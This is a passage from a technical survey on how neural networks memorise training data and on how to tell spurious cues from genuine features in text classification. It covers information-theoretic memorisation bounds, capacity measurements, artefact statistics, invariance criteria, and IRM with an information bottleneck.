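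Measures of how much a model learns in fine-tuning don't show which feature it learned. Donoway and colleagues stress that their measure records how much prediction improves, not how, so a model could score well by learning either the content feature or the cue. When a few examples are enough to raise a pretrained model's accuracy, pretraining may have made either the right feature or a shortcut easy to learn.

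## What do a model's weights memorise, and do they have to?

A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whether it learns a cue, a content feature or a single odd example. I(W;D) measures how much the weights W reveal about the whole training set D, while I(X;Z) measures how much the representation Z reveals about the one text X that the model is reading. An untrained network's representation can identify every text even though its weights contain no information about the training set.

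MINER's divergence term does not prevent a tagger from looking up memorised names. Such a tagger shows the opposite pattern, with little information in its representation of each name and much more in its weights. Suppose it has memorised 1,000 names, each with one of four equally common types. Its representation of a name may hold only the 2 bits that identify the type, but its weights hold 2 bits for every name, or 2,000 bits about the training labels. Compressing the representation need not remove any of the information in the weights.

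Achille and Soatto prove that limiting how much information a network's weights hold about the training set also caps how much a layer's output can retain about its input. They limit this information by adding random noise to the weights. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, each with ten small squares placed at random. As they reduced the information in the weights, the representation retained less about the squares but as much as before about the digit. The squares had no relation to the label, so the test does not show what would happen to a cue that predicts the label.

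### The memorised part of the loss

Achille and Soatto split the expected training loss into four terms. Let x and y be all the texts and labels in the training set, and θ the unknown distribution that generated them. The cross-entropy is

H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,W) + KL − I(y;W|x,θ)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H(y\|x,θ) | uncertainty about the labels that remains even for someone who knows the distribution |
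| I(θ;y\|x,W) | what the labels reveal about the distribution that the weights have missed |
| KL | the gap between the network's predictions and the best ones its weights could support |
| I(y;W\|x,θ) | what the weights hold about these particular labels beyond what the distribution implies |

The last term has a minus sign, so memorising labels lowers the loss. In the toy example with F at 95%, C and F together leave 0.171 bits of uncertainty about the label of each sentence pair, or 1,710 bits for 10,000 pairs. A network with a training loss of zero must have memorised all 1,710 bits. The exceptions in this example are random, so memorising them does not help the network label new pairs.

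Nobody can compute the memorised term without knowing θ, but it never exceeds I(W;D). Achille and Soatto therefore propose to minimise

cross-entropy + β I(W;D)

Penalising the information in the weights should limit overfitting because describing the distribution takes at most H(θ) of information, however large the dataset, while memorising labels takes more with every example. With enough data and a suitable penalty coefficient β, the model can lower its penalised loss by learning the distribution but not by memorising the labels.

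The penalty does not target shortcuts. The crowd workers' habit of putting "not" in contradictions is part of θ, so a network that learns it has learned something true about the training distribution. The memorised term covers the exceptions, such as one particular entailment that contains a negation. Because a simple cue takes few bits to store, a strong penalty could even favour the shortcut, as a small training set does under description length.

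### Random labels

Random labels provide a clean test of memorisation because there is no rule to learn. Achille and Soatto replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Memorising a label then reduces the loss by up to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and adds β times that reduction to the penalty. The best network should memorise every label if β is below 1 and none if β is above 1.

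The networks came close to this prediction. For training sets of various sizes, they switched sharply from fitting the random labels to not fitting them near β = 1, and three different architectures switched at similar values. With real labels, the network could fit the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1, presumably because a rule that covers many images takes less information than storing each label.

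Achille and Soatto also measured how the information in the weights changed as they randomised more of the labels. Going from real labels to entirely random ones added about 4.3 bits per image, somewhat more than the 3.32 bits in a label. Their estimate is an upper bound with an arbitrary constant, so only differences between estimates are meaningful.

### Why rare examples may be worth memorising

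Real exceptions, unlike random labels, may recur in new data. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare, and assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Zheng and Jiang found plausible examples of such rare subpopulations in SNLI. In one of the most memorised entailments, a man plays a keyboard in the premise and a piano in the hypothesis, a pairing that occurs only twice in their training data.

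Suppose a subpopulation appears once among n training examples. It may make up about 1/n of all texts, so that fitting the example is likely to improve later predictions. Or it may be so rare that it will practically never appear again. A learner cannot tell from one example which case it is in, so to gain the benefit in the first case it must also memorise examples in the second. The same applies to a mislabelled example if its label is still the best available guess.

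Feldman calculates how much accuracy a learner loses by not memorising. The calculation uses 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples will be singletons, the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and one that does not fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

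The effect in Zheng and Jiang's experiments was smaller. Removing the most memorised 30% of training sentences from SST-2, the film review dataset, lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. Removing memorised examples also did more harm than removing random ones on SNLI and on a set of questions sorted by topic. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

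### Tasks that force a learner to store its examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, construct tasks in which an accurate learner must store most of the input as well as the label, which takes only a few bits. They measure I(D;W|θ), the information the weights W contain about the training set D when the distribution θ is already known. For n examples of d bits each, they prove that any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must store at least a fixed fraction of all nd bits, whatever its algorithm or type of model.

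Brown and colleagues analyse a task in which the learner must name the cluster that a string of bits came from. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small fraction of the positions, and coin flips set the rest. With 1,000 clusters, one training example per cluster and strings of 10,000 bits, each cluster fixes about 350 positions at the difficulty they analyse, but a single example does not show which positions are fixed.

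A new string from the same cluster matches the training example in those 350 positions and in about half of the others, or about 5,175 in all. An unrelated string matches in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The gap is therefore 3.5 standard deviations, and on average only 0.2 of the 999 other training strings would match that well by chance. If the model had stored only half of each string, the gap would shrink to 2.5 standard deviations, and about 7 of the others would match that well. The model therefore needs most of the bits, although over 96% of them have nothing to do with the cluster. The proof for this task cannot show that the model must store more than 72% of the bits, but Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true share is close to 100%.

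The other task resembles predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has its own random string. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point and with some bits wrong, and its label is the next bit. Since a test question can be about any position, the learner has to keep everything it saw, including the errors, which it cannot identify. Brown and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal learner for this task must store almost all the information in a large subset of the examples.

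Both proofs depend on singletons, which are training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are as many equally common subpopulations as training examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. In a variant, half of the data come from subpopulations so rare that they will almost certainly never appear again. As in Feldman's argument, the learner can't distinguish these useless examples from the useful ones, so it must store them in full.

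Clusters with only one training example complicate the case for penalising I(W;D), the information the weights hold about the training data. Achille and Soatto reason that a network needs to store only information about the distribution, but no learner can separate that information from the accidental details of a single example. A strong penalty would therefore reduce accuracy on rare groups.

Less memorisation is needed as training examples accumulate. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study the simpler problem of deciding whether a string belongs to a given cluster. For clusters like those above, each additional example cuts the necessary memorisation to about a quarter of its previous level, up to logarithmic factors. If two examples disagree at a position, the cluster does not fix the value there, so the learner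 can drop that position. For clusters of points with normally distributed coordinates, the necessary memorisation falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

Brown and colleagues also assume that subpopulations are independent, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification for language. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear whether such results extend to more typical datasets. The results probably apply less to fine-tuned language models. Storage is unavoidable in Brown and colleagues' tasks because useful and irrelevant bits look alike, whereas a pretrained model can often distinguish the opinion in a film review from the name of the cinema.

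The theorem does not show that anyone could extract the stored information, but in the researchers' experiments, simple attacks on small classifiers trained on the cluster task recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average. A classifier can therefore store its inputs even though it outputs only labels.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a language model can store by training it on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because nothing in a sequence was predictable, a trained model that can encode one in 300 bits must have memorised the other 404.

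In one experiment, GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorised more bits in total as their training datasets grew, until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not store data.

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more data, and counted as memorised only what the smaller model encoded better. The models memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. Their loss on new text began to improve only after that, possibly because a full model has to share information between passages. This comparison with a reference model counts a spurious cue as generalisation if the reference model has learned it too.

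Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test on LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all of the same model's weights were trainable.

Capacity may not be proportional to the number of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recall random facts, such as which country a capital city belongs to. They looked for the narrowest network that got every fact right, and found that the required width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, over a range of 45 to 49,920 facts. They attribute earlier linear estimates to short training and poorly tuned settings.

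However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and grows with the number of facts. For N random facts, the table's size and the information to store both grow roughly as N log N. If the count included the table, bits per parameter might stay about the same.

### Classifiers and taggers

These capacities don't carry over directly to classifiers. A text generator can lower its loss by memorising any word in its training text, but a classifier's loss measures only how well it predicts labels. Each of Morris and colleagues' sequences contained 704 bits to memorise, while a label in SNLI contains at most 1.58 bits.

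In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used random labels to measure the capacity of small transformers and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, BERT's 110 million parameters could hold about 100 times the label information in SNLI's 550,000 training pairs. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why a fine-tuned classifier generalises.

A model with enough capacity to memorise its training data does not always do so. Song and Ye trained transformers on modular division, and some learned the rule straight away despite having far more capacity than they needed to memorise the answers. Larger models memorised faster, and the size at which models began to memorise before learning the rule correlated with the size at which memorising random labels became faster than learning the rule.

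Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is closer to ordinary supervised training. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, and it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, although it could hold millions. In another task, they planted random two-digit codes in the training data, and the adapter learned 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a code that appeared four times. Fine-tuning evidently stored what the model could not work out, much as a tagger might memorise a name whose context does not reveal its type.

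Memorised labels can be spread across many of a model's layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, changed 15% of the training labels in 12 text classification tasks and fine-tuned 12-layer models until they had memorised the wrong labels. Replacing or retraining any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, undoing it completely required replacing or retraining 7 to 10 layers.

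In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied name tagging on CoNLL 2003. When they randomised some of the labels, BERT learned the general patterns within a few passes through the data, stopped improving for several more, and only then memorised the wrong labels. If training stopped during the plateau, randomising 30% of the labels lowered validation performance by only 0.9%.

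BERT handled rare classes badly, however. It needed about 25 sentences containing a location before it could recognise new locations at all, and about 100 to do so well. With fewer, it still fitted the training sentences. Memorising those sentences evidently brought little benefit here, contrary to Feldman's assumption that fitting one example helps with similar ones.

The plateau may also depend on the errors being random. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated errors in name tagging with real ones from crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models. As in Tänzer and colleagues' work, taggers memorised the simulated errors late, but they began memorising the real ones immediately. Real errors probably follow patterns. For example, a crowd worker might label every football club as a place, and a tagger can learn a pattern like that as easily as any other cue.

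## Which words that predict the label are spurious?

Measures computed from the training distribution cannot show whether a word predicts the label because of its meaning or because of crowd workers' writing habits, so calling the link spurious requires a further standard. Researchers have proposed several standards and disagree even about ordinary words such as "amazing" and "not".

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. In a task that is meant to test understanding of language, they argue, no single word should give any information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every word xᵢ

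p(y|xᵢ) = 0.5

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single word should predict the label on its own. "Amazing" occurs more often in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. By this standard, its correlation with praise is an artefact, just like the correlation between "not" and contradiction. They accept that the word is useful if the only goal is to sort reviews accurately, but object to the correlation in datasets meant to test whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

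They model human bias as a filter on an ideal source of texts. Suppose someone draws a review from a source in which "amazing" is equally common under both labels. If the review contains the word and is negative, the person discards it with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining reviews with the word, the share that are positive is

1/(2 − r)

When r is 0.89, the share is 90%. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the 90% easier to detect but doesn't bring it back to 50%.

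### A test for single words

To find such artefacts, Gardner and colleagues compare p̂, the share of a word's n occurrences that have a given label, with p₀, the share expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In SNLI, which has three labels, p₀ is one third. The significance level was 0.01 divided by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, to limit false alarms from testing so many words. At that level, a word needs a z of about 4.96 to count as an artefact.

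Earlier studies mostly ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log₂ [p̂(y|x)/p(y)]. When the labels are balanced, this ranking depends only on how often a word's occurrences have the label, as a share of the total. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible PMI, 1.58 bits, although its z is only 1.4. Researchers therefore added arbitrary cut-offs to exclude rare words.

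Under the z-test, the more often a word occurs, the smaller the share of its occurrences that must have the same label for it to count as an artefact. A word that occurs 100 times needs a share of at least 57%, which is a PMI of 0.77 bits, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%, a PMI of 0.10 bits. A PMI cut-off of, say, 0.5 bits would include the first word but exclude the second. Yet using either word to encode whether each of its examples has that label saves about 17 bits in total, at 0.165 bits per occurrence for the first word and 0.0018 for the second. The z-test, like description length, depends on this total saving, whereas PMI ignores how often the word occurs.

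The additional words the test finds in SNLI are often common and apparently harmless. "For" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues tested whether models respond to such words by giving one-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words that had the highest z with the 50 that had the lowest. The label's probability was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. The researchers concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

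A significant z shows that a correlation exists, but doesn't show that it is harmful. With enough data, even a tiny departure from one third becomes significant, so a random quarter of SNLI contains far fewer detectable artefacts than the full dataset. The number of artefacts is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

Editing the texts can remove artefacts, but only if the edits change the label about half the time. Gardner and colleagues proved this under strong independence assumptions, then examined two sets of hand-edited examples. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, 43% of the edits containing the typical word changed the answer, and almost no word in the edited questions was still an artefact. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals. One likely reason is that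 an editor who turns praise into criticism replaces "amazing" with "awful", which leaves each word with its usual label.

### Balanced words can form unbalanced phrases

A model can still memorise phrases when single words are balanced across labels. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so the set satisfies the strict condition. A model could still learn that "very good" means praise, and it would then misread "not very good".

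By the same reasoning, two-word and three-word phrases are spurious too, since a longer context can reverse their meaning. But in this example, a dataset that balances both labels for every pair of words leaves a model nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all the information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning.

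They also doubt that the strict condition is desirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader who made none would understand less. This argument applies better to "amazing" than to words such as "cat", which predicts contradiction in SNLI only because of how crowd workers wrote.

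### Pizza, negation and the meaning of "delicious"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word is informative about the label from whether the label is counterfactually invariant to the word, meaning that changing only that word would never change the label. The strict view combines these two ideas.

Eisenstein's toy grammar produces restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was delicious". Each has a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it. The food can still be correlated with the sentiment, because the grammar chooses the two together:

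- pizza with positive sentiment, or sushi with negative: probability (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza with negative sentiment, or sushi with positive: probability (1 − α)/4 each

Then P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.8, this probability is 0.9, and the food word provides 0.531 bits of information about the sentiment, as much as the negation cue in the earlier toy example. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged. A word can therefore be informative about the label even when the label is counterfactually invariant to it.

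Conversely, a word can be uninformative on its own even though the label depends on it. A positive review can say that the food "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one that it "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If all four phrases are equally common, "wasn't" appears equally often under both labels, and so does "delicious", so neither word alone carries any information about the label. Yet adding or removing the negation always reverses the sentiment, and so does switching the adjective.

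The table compares this balanced case with a more natural one, in which 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews contain a negation. Information is in bits, and α is 0.8 throughout.

| Part of the review | Information, 10% negated | Information, 50% negated | Does changing it alter the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.531 | 0.531 | No |
| Negation | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Adjective | 0.531 | 0 | Yes |
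| Negation and adjective together | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the natural case, "pizza" and "delicious" have the same mutual information with the label, so that measure cannot distinguish them, and the strict view treats both as artefacts. Eisenstein points out that we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hardly any who would use "amazing" as an insult. Word co-occurrence rates change more readily between sources of text than word meanings do, so a model that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail on text from another source.

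Meeting the strict condition also requires much more than removing bias. Gardner and colleagues attribute violations to effects such as annotators' habits, but in the symmetric case of the grammar above, the adjective is informative unless reviewers negate exactly half of their sentences, and negating some other share is not a bias. A larger grammar adds more conditions of this kind, so real text will almost never meet them all.

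Conditional mutual information separates the food from the adjective here, because the food adds nothing about the sentiment once the negation and the adjective are known. But this relies on the text determining the label, which may not be true in SNLI, where crowd workers were given a label and wrote text to fit it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) therefore sorts shortcuts by the process that creates them, such as a label that influences the wording or a selection of examples that favours some combinations.

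Eisenstein recommends looking for words that help predict the label even though changing them should not change it. Identifying these words requires knowledge of the task. For example, the sentiment of a film review should not change with the names of the actors, even if films with certain actors get better reviews. MINER's swap of "Berlin" for "Iceland" relies on a similar judgement about names and their types.

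Negation remains a difficult case. Much of the concern about spurious cues in language began with "not" in natural language inference, but changing "not" changes the label, so invariance gives no reason to discard it. In the toy grammar, neither criterion distinguishes in principle between the negation and the adjective. Eisenstein suggests that comparing tasks might distinguish them, if one prefers words that are directly informative about only a few kinds of label.

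### Irrelevant names and necessary negations

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by distinguishing two reasons not to rely on a word. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. A negation is often necessary for finding the right label, although it is not sufficient by itself. They define two probabilities for a word x and a label y:

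PN = Pr[label is no longer y after replacing x | text contains x and has label y]

PS = Pr[label becomes y after inserting x | text lacks x and has another label]

PN is the probability of necessity, and PS is the probability of sufficiency. Replacing "Spielberg" in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive, so the name has a PN of zero. If the premise describes a sum growing over time and the hypothesis says it "will not grow", removing "not" removes the contradiction. Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then labelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation, though the first two are rough because there were so few examples.

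Their measure of spuriousness, 1 − PS, gives an odd result in Eisenstein's grammar. Inserting a negation into a positive review with a plain verb always makes it negative, so negation has a PS of 1 for the negative label and a spuriousness of 0. Yet when half of all reviews are negated, a model that answers "negative" whenever it sees a negation is right only half the time. In natural language inference, negation's PS would be lower because adding "not" to a neutral hypothesis usually leaves it neutral.

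PN depends on which replacements are allowed. Changing "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor" reduces the overlap with the premise and changes the label, but it also changes who paid. Replacing "the actor" with "an actor" reduces the overlap and leaves the label alone. If only synonyms were allowed, word overlap would look irrelevant. A writer can often remove the word "not" without changing the meaning, for example by turning "not happy" into "unhappy", so the particular word may be unnecessary even though the meaning of the negation is necessary.

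Joshi and colleagues tested the effects of trying to remove each kind of feature. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses so that 90% of the pairs with it were neutral. They compared this feature with word overlap.

In the first experiment, they balanced the labels within each group, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Whether models were trained on pairs with the punctuation or without it, they did about equally well on both kinds. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in their training data. Recognising entailment probably takes different knowledge in the two groups. A high-overlap pair may require only the knowledge that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require the knowledge that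 northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels therefore made overlap useless as a shortcut during training, but didn't prepare models trained on high-overlap pairs for low-overlap ones.

The second experiment removed the feature from the representation by repeatedly training a linear classifier to detect it and deleting the direction that classifier used. After about 300 rounds, when word overlap had become hard to detect, accuracy on the main task dropped sharply for high-overlap pairs that were not entailments. Removing the punctuation feature made little difference. Removing negation also caused a sudden drop in accuracy, but only after more rounds.

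A penalty on information about a named cue, like the one Li and colleagues applied to length in reward models, can also remove information the model needs. To understand "not good", a model has to combine the negation with the adjective, and the combination reveals that a negation is present. A penalty strong enough to hide the negation would also damage the combination.

A third experiment used a score based on description length to measure how easily a classifier could extract the feature after training designed to prevent shortcuts. For word overlap, all four training methods raised the score slightly, from 3.5 to between 3.6 and 4.7. For punctuation, the score fell from 47.6 to 10.2 when the researchers balanced the data and to 14.7 when they gave more weight to the worst group. The other two methods barely changed it, at 42.9 and 48.5. So a model trained to avoid a shortcut may represent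 the cue as clearly as before, which is not necessarily a failure if the cue is necessary.

Testing for reliance also differs between the two kinds. A model that changes its answer when someone replaces a director's name is relying on the name, but one that changes its answer when someone removes "not" may be right to do so. Testers can instead keep the cue fixed and vary the rest of the text, but the new text can be harder for other reasons. On high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time in MultiNLI and 56.2% in HANS. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the model's lower score there cannot be due to overlap alone.

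### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Necessary words often matter only in combination. Partial information decomposition, which Halder and colleagues used to measure spuriousness, classifies such information as synergistic, separate from unique and redundant information. A source provides its unique and redundant information when used alone, but adds its unique and synergistic information when the other source is already known.

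Halder and colleagues illustrate unique, redundant and synergistic information with three random bits. One source contains the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted copy of the third. The other contains the second bit and the key. The first bit is unique to the first source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both the encrypted copy and the key.

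When half of the reviews in Eisenstein's grammar are negated, the negation and the adjective together provide 1 bit of information about the sentiment, all of it synergistic. When only 10% are negated, 0.531 bits are unique to the adjective and 0.469 are synergistic. The strict view of Gardner and colleagues in effect requires every task to resemble the first case.

The negation and adjective together determine the sentiment, so if they are the other source, the food has no unique information and its 0.531 bits are all redundant. Halder and colleagues' measure, which counts only the cue's unique information, would assign zero spuriousness to "pizza", the clearest spurious cue in the grammar. An ideal classifier would not need the word, but a trained one might still rely on it, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

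The evidence for the measure comes from images. Besides the bird photographs in Waterbirds, Halder and colleagues used two versions of Dominoes with different degrees of bias. Each Dominoes image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck. The label is the vehicle and the cue is the digit. The table shows the estimated information unique to the cue, in bits, and a network's accuracy on its worst combination of cue and label.

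| Dataset | Unique to cue, biased data | Worst accuracy, biased data | Unique to cue, balanced data | Worst accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 29.8% | 0.0001 | 86.6% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 90.7% | 0.0002 | 91.4% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 79.8% | 0.246 | 86.9% |

Within each dataset, lowering the unique information was associated with higher accuracy on the worst group. Blending land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds had a similar effect. It left almost no unique information, and accuracy on the worst group was 90% to 93%.

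However, the measure does not predict accuracy across datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same unique information, but their worst accuracies differ by 61 percentage points. The value of 0.246 bits for the balanced version of Dominoes 2.0 is also suspicious. If all four combinations of digit and vehicle are equally common, the digit provides no information about the label, so its unique information should be zero. Either the balancing was incomplete or the estimate is wrong. Halder and colleagues warn that small changes in a dataset can greatly alter the values.

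*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2025) revises the group's earlier proposal. It examines what several candidate measures capture and miss, and introduces a new one. The new measure's values agreed with worst-group accuracy in tests on six datasets.

Applying the decomposition to every word in a sentence is impractical because the number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). The text can be grouped into two sources, but defining and computing the redundant part is still difficult, according to *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026). Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) use two sources in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large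 Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, where they compare each step of a model's reasoning with the earlier steps to find repetition rather than spurious cues.

A person still has to choose which source is the cue, and the formula works equally well with the two reversed. Suppose the adjective matches the sentiment 90% of the time and the food matches it 80% of the time. If someone labels the adjective the cue and the food the content, the adjective has 0.253 bits of unique information, which the measure counts as spuriousness.

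A pretrained model might help decide which predictive words are spurious. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that a spurious property is independent of the task in the broad pretraining data, so its link with the task in the fine-tuning data is improbable under the pretrained model. A method based on this assumption could expose a habit peculiar to one group of crowd workers, but it would be less likely to expose the link between a famous director's name and praise, which probably appears many times in the pretraining text.

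## What lets a method reject a cue that predicts the training labels?

Minimising loss on one set of labels does not penalise the use of a cue that helps predict them. A method needs extra knowledge to reject such a cue. People can supply it by keeping data from different sources apart, adding edited texts, sorting the examples into groups, or judging which words a reader would not need.

### Data from several environments

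Suppose two crowds of workers wrote the sentence pairs in the toy example. The negation cue C matches the label 70% of the time in the first crowd's data and 90% in the second's. The content feature F matches the label 95% of the time in both. Each crowd's data form one environment, E. If engineers pool the data, C matches the label 80% of the time and looks like any other useful feature. If they keep the environments separate, they can see that a negation means a 70% chance of contradiction in one and 90% in the other.

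A representation Z is invariant if

I(Y;E|Z) = 0

This means that for someone who knows Z, learning which environment a text came from does not change the probabilities of the labels. If the labels are balanced and the environments are equally large, C violates the condition:

I(Y;E|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,E) = 0.722 − ½(0.881 + 0.469) = 0.047 bits

The value is zero for F alone and 0.013 bits for C and F together, so adding the content feature does not remove the violation.

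A representation that records the environment always satisfies the condition, even if it also keeps the cue, because E then adds no further information. For example, if spelling habits reveal which crowd wrote a pair, a model can satisfy the condition by keeping those habits along with the cue. Marty and colleagues' networks did something similar when they memorised edge patterns that identified the environment.

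Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns invariance into a training objective:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

Here Φ computes the representation, w predicts the label from it, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. With cross-entropy loss, the best classifier for an environment outputs that environment's true label probabilities given the representation. One classifier can therefore be best in every environment only if those probabilities are the same for any representation value that environments share.

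Checking this constraint exactly would mean solving a second optimisation problem at every step of training. The usual approximation, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, as log odds, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is non-zero if making every prediction more confident, or less, would reduce the loss in that environment. A classifier that uses only C and assigns it the pooled probability of 80% has log odds of 1.386. Its derivative is 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 in the first environment and −0.139 in the second. These cancel when the data are pooled, but the sum of their squares is positive.

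IRMv1 is weaker than the condition it approximates, because its penalty tests only the overall level of confidence. For example, when F matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier can use C by setting its log odds to about 5.0 when C and F agree, and to 0.9 in favour of F when they disagree. In each environment, its overconfidence on some texts offsets its underconfidence on others, so both derivatives are practically zero. Its average loss is 0.244 bits, compared with 0.286 for F alone, so its IRMv1 objective is lower however large λ is. If F matches the label only 75% of the time, no classifier that treats the two labels alike can use C and avoid the penalty in this way.

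The general information bottleneck showed the opposite pattern in the toy example. It could drop the cue when F was reliable but kept it when F was unreliable.

### Combining invariance with a bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues distinguish fully informative content features from partially informative ones, and prove that invariance and compression complement each other in linear models. In their simplest example, a binary content feature determines the label, and a cue agrees with that feature more often in some environments than in others. A linear classifier labels every training example correctly if it gives the content feature more weight than the cue. No classifier makes fewer errors in any environment, so this one satisfies the invariance constraint when the loss is the error rate, and adding environments does not help reject the cue.

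Such a classifier is harmless until the cue takes values it never took in training. Suppose the content counts two points for or against contradiction, and each negation counts one point for it. If training hypotheses contain at most one negation, the content always decides the label. But the classifier would label a hypothesis with three negations a contradiction even when the content counts against it.

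A bottleneck lets a method reject a cue that predicts the training labels. If the cue agrees with the content 90% of the time, keeping both takes 1.47 bits, while keeping only the content takes 1 bit and predicts the labels equally well.

In a second example, the bottleneck selects the wrong feature. The label records whether two binary content features differ, with some random errors, and the cue copies the label with fewer errors. The cue therefore predicts the label better than the two content features do, and keeping it takes 1 bit instead of 2. Only the invariance constraint can exclude the cue, because the cue's error rate varies between environments.

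Ahuja and colleagues therefore choose the representation with the lowest entropy among the accurate ones that satisfy the constraint. In practice, they add IRMv1's penalty and a penalty on the variance of the network's output, which stands in for entropy. Their guarantee for fully informative features assumes that the content features in the test data stay within the range seen in training. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee success without an assumption of this kind. The table gives accuracy on test data where the cue's link with the label has changed.

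| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour adds nothing to the shape | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Digits, colour adds information | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (photographs of objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

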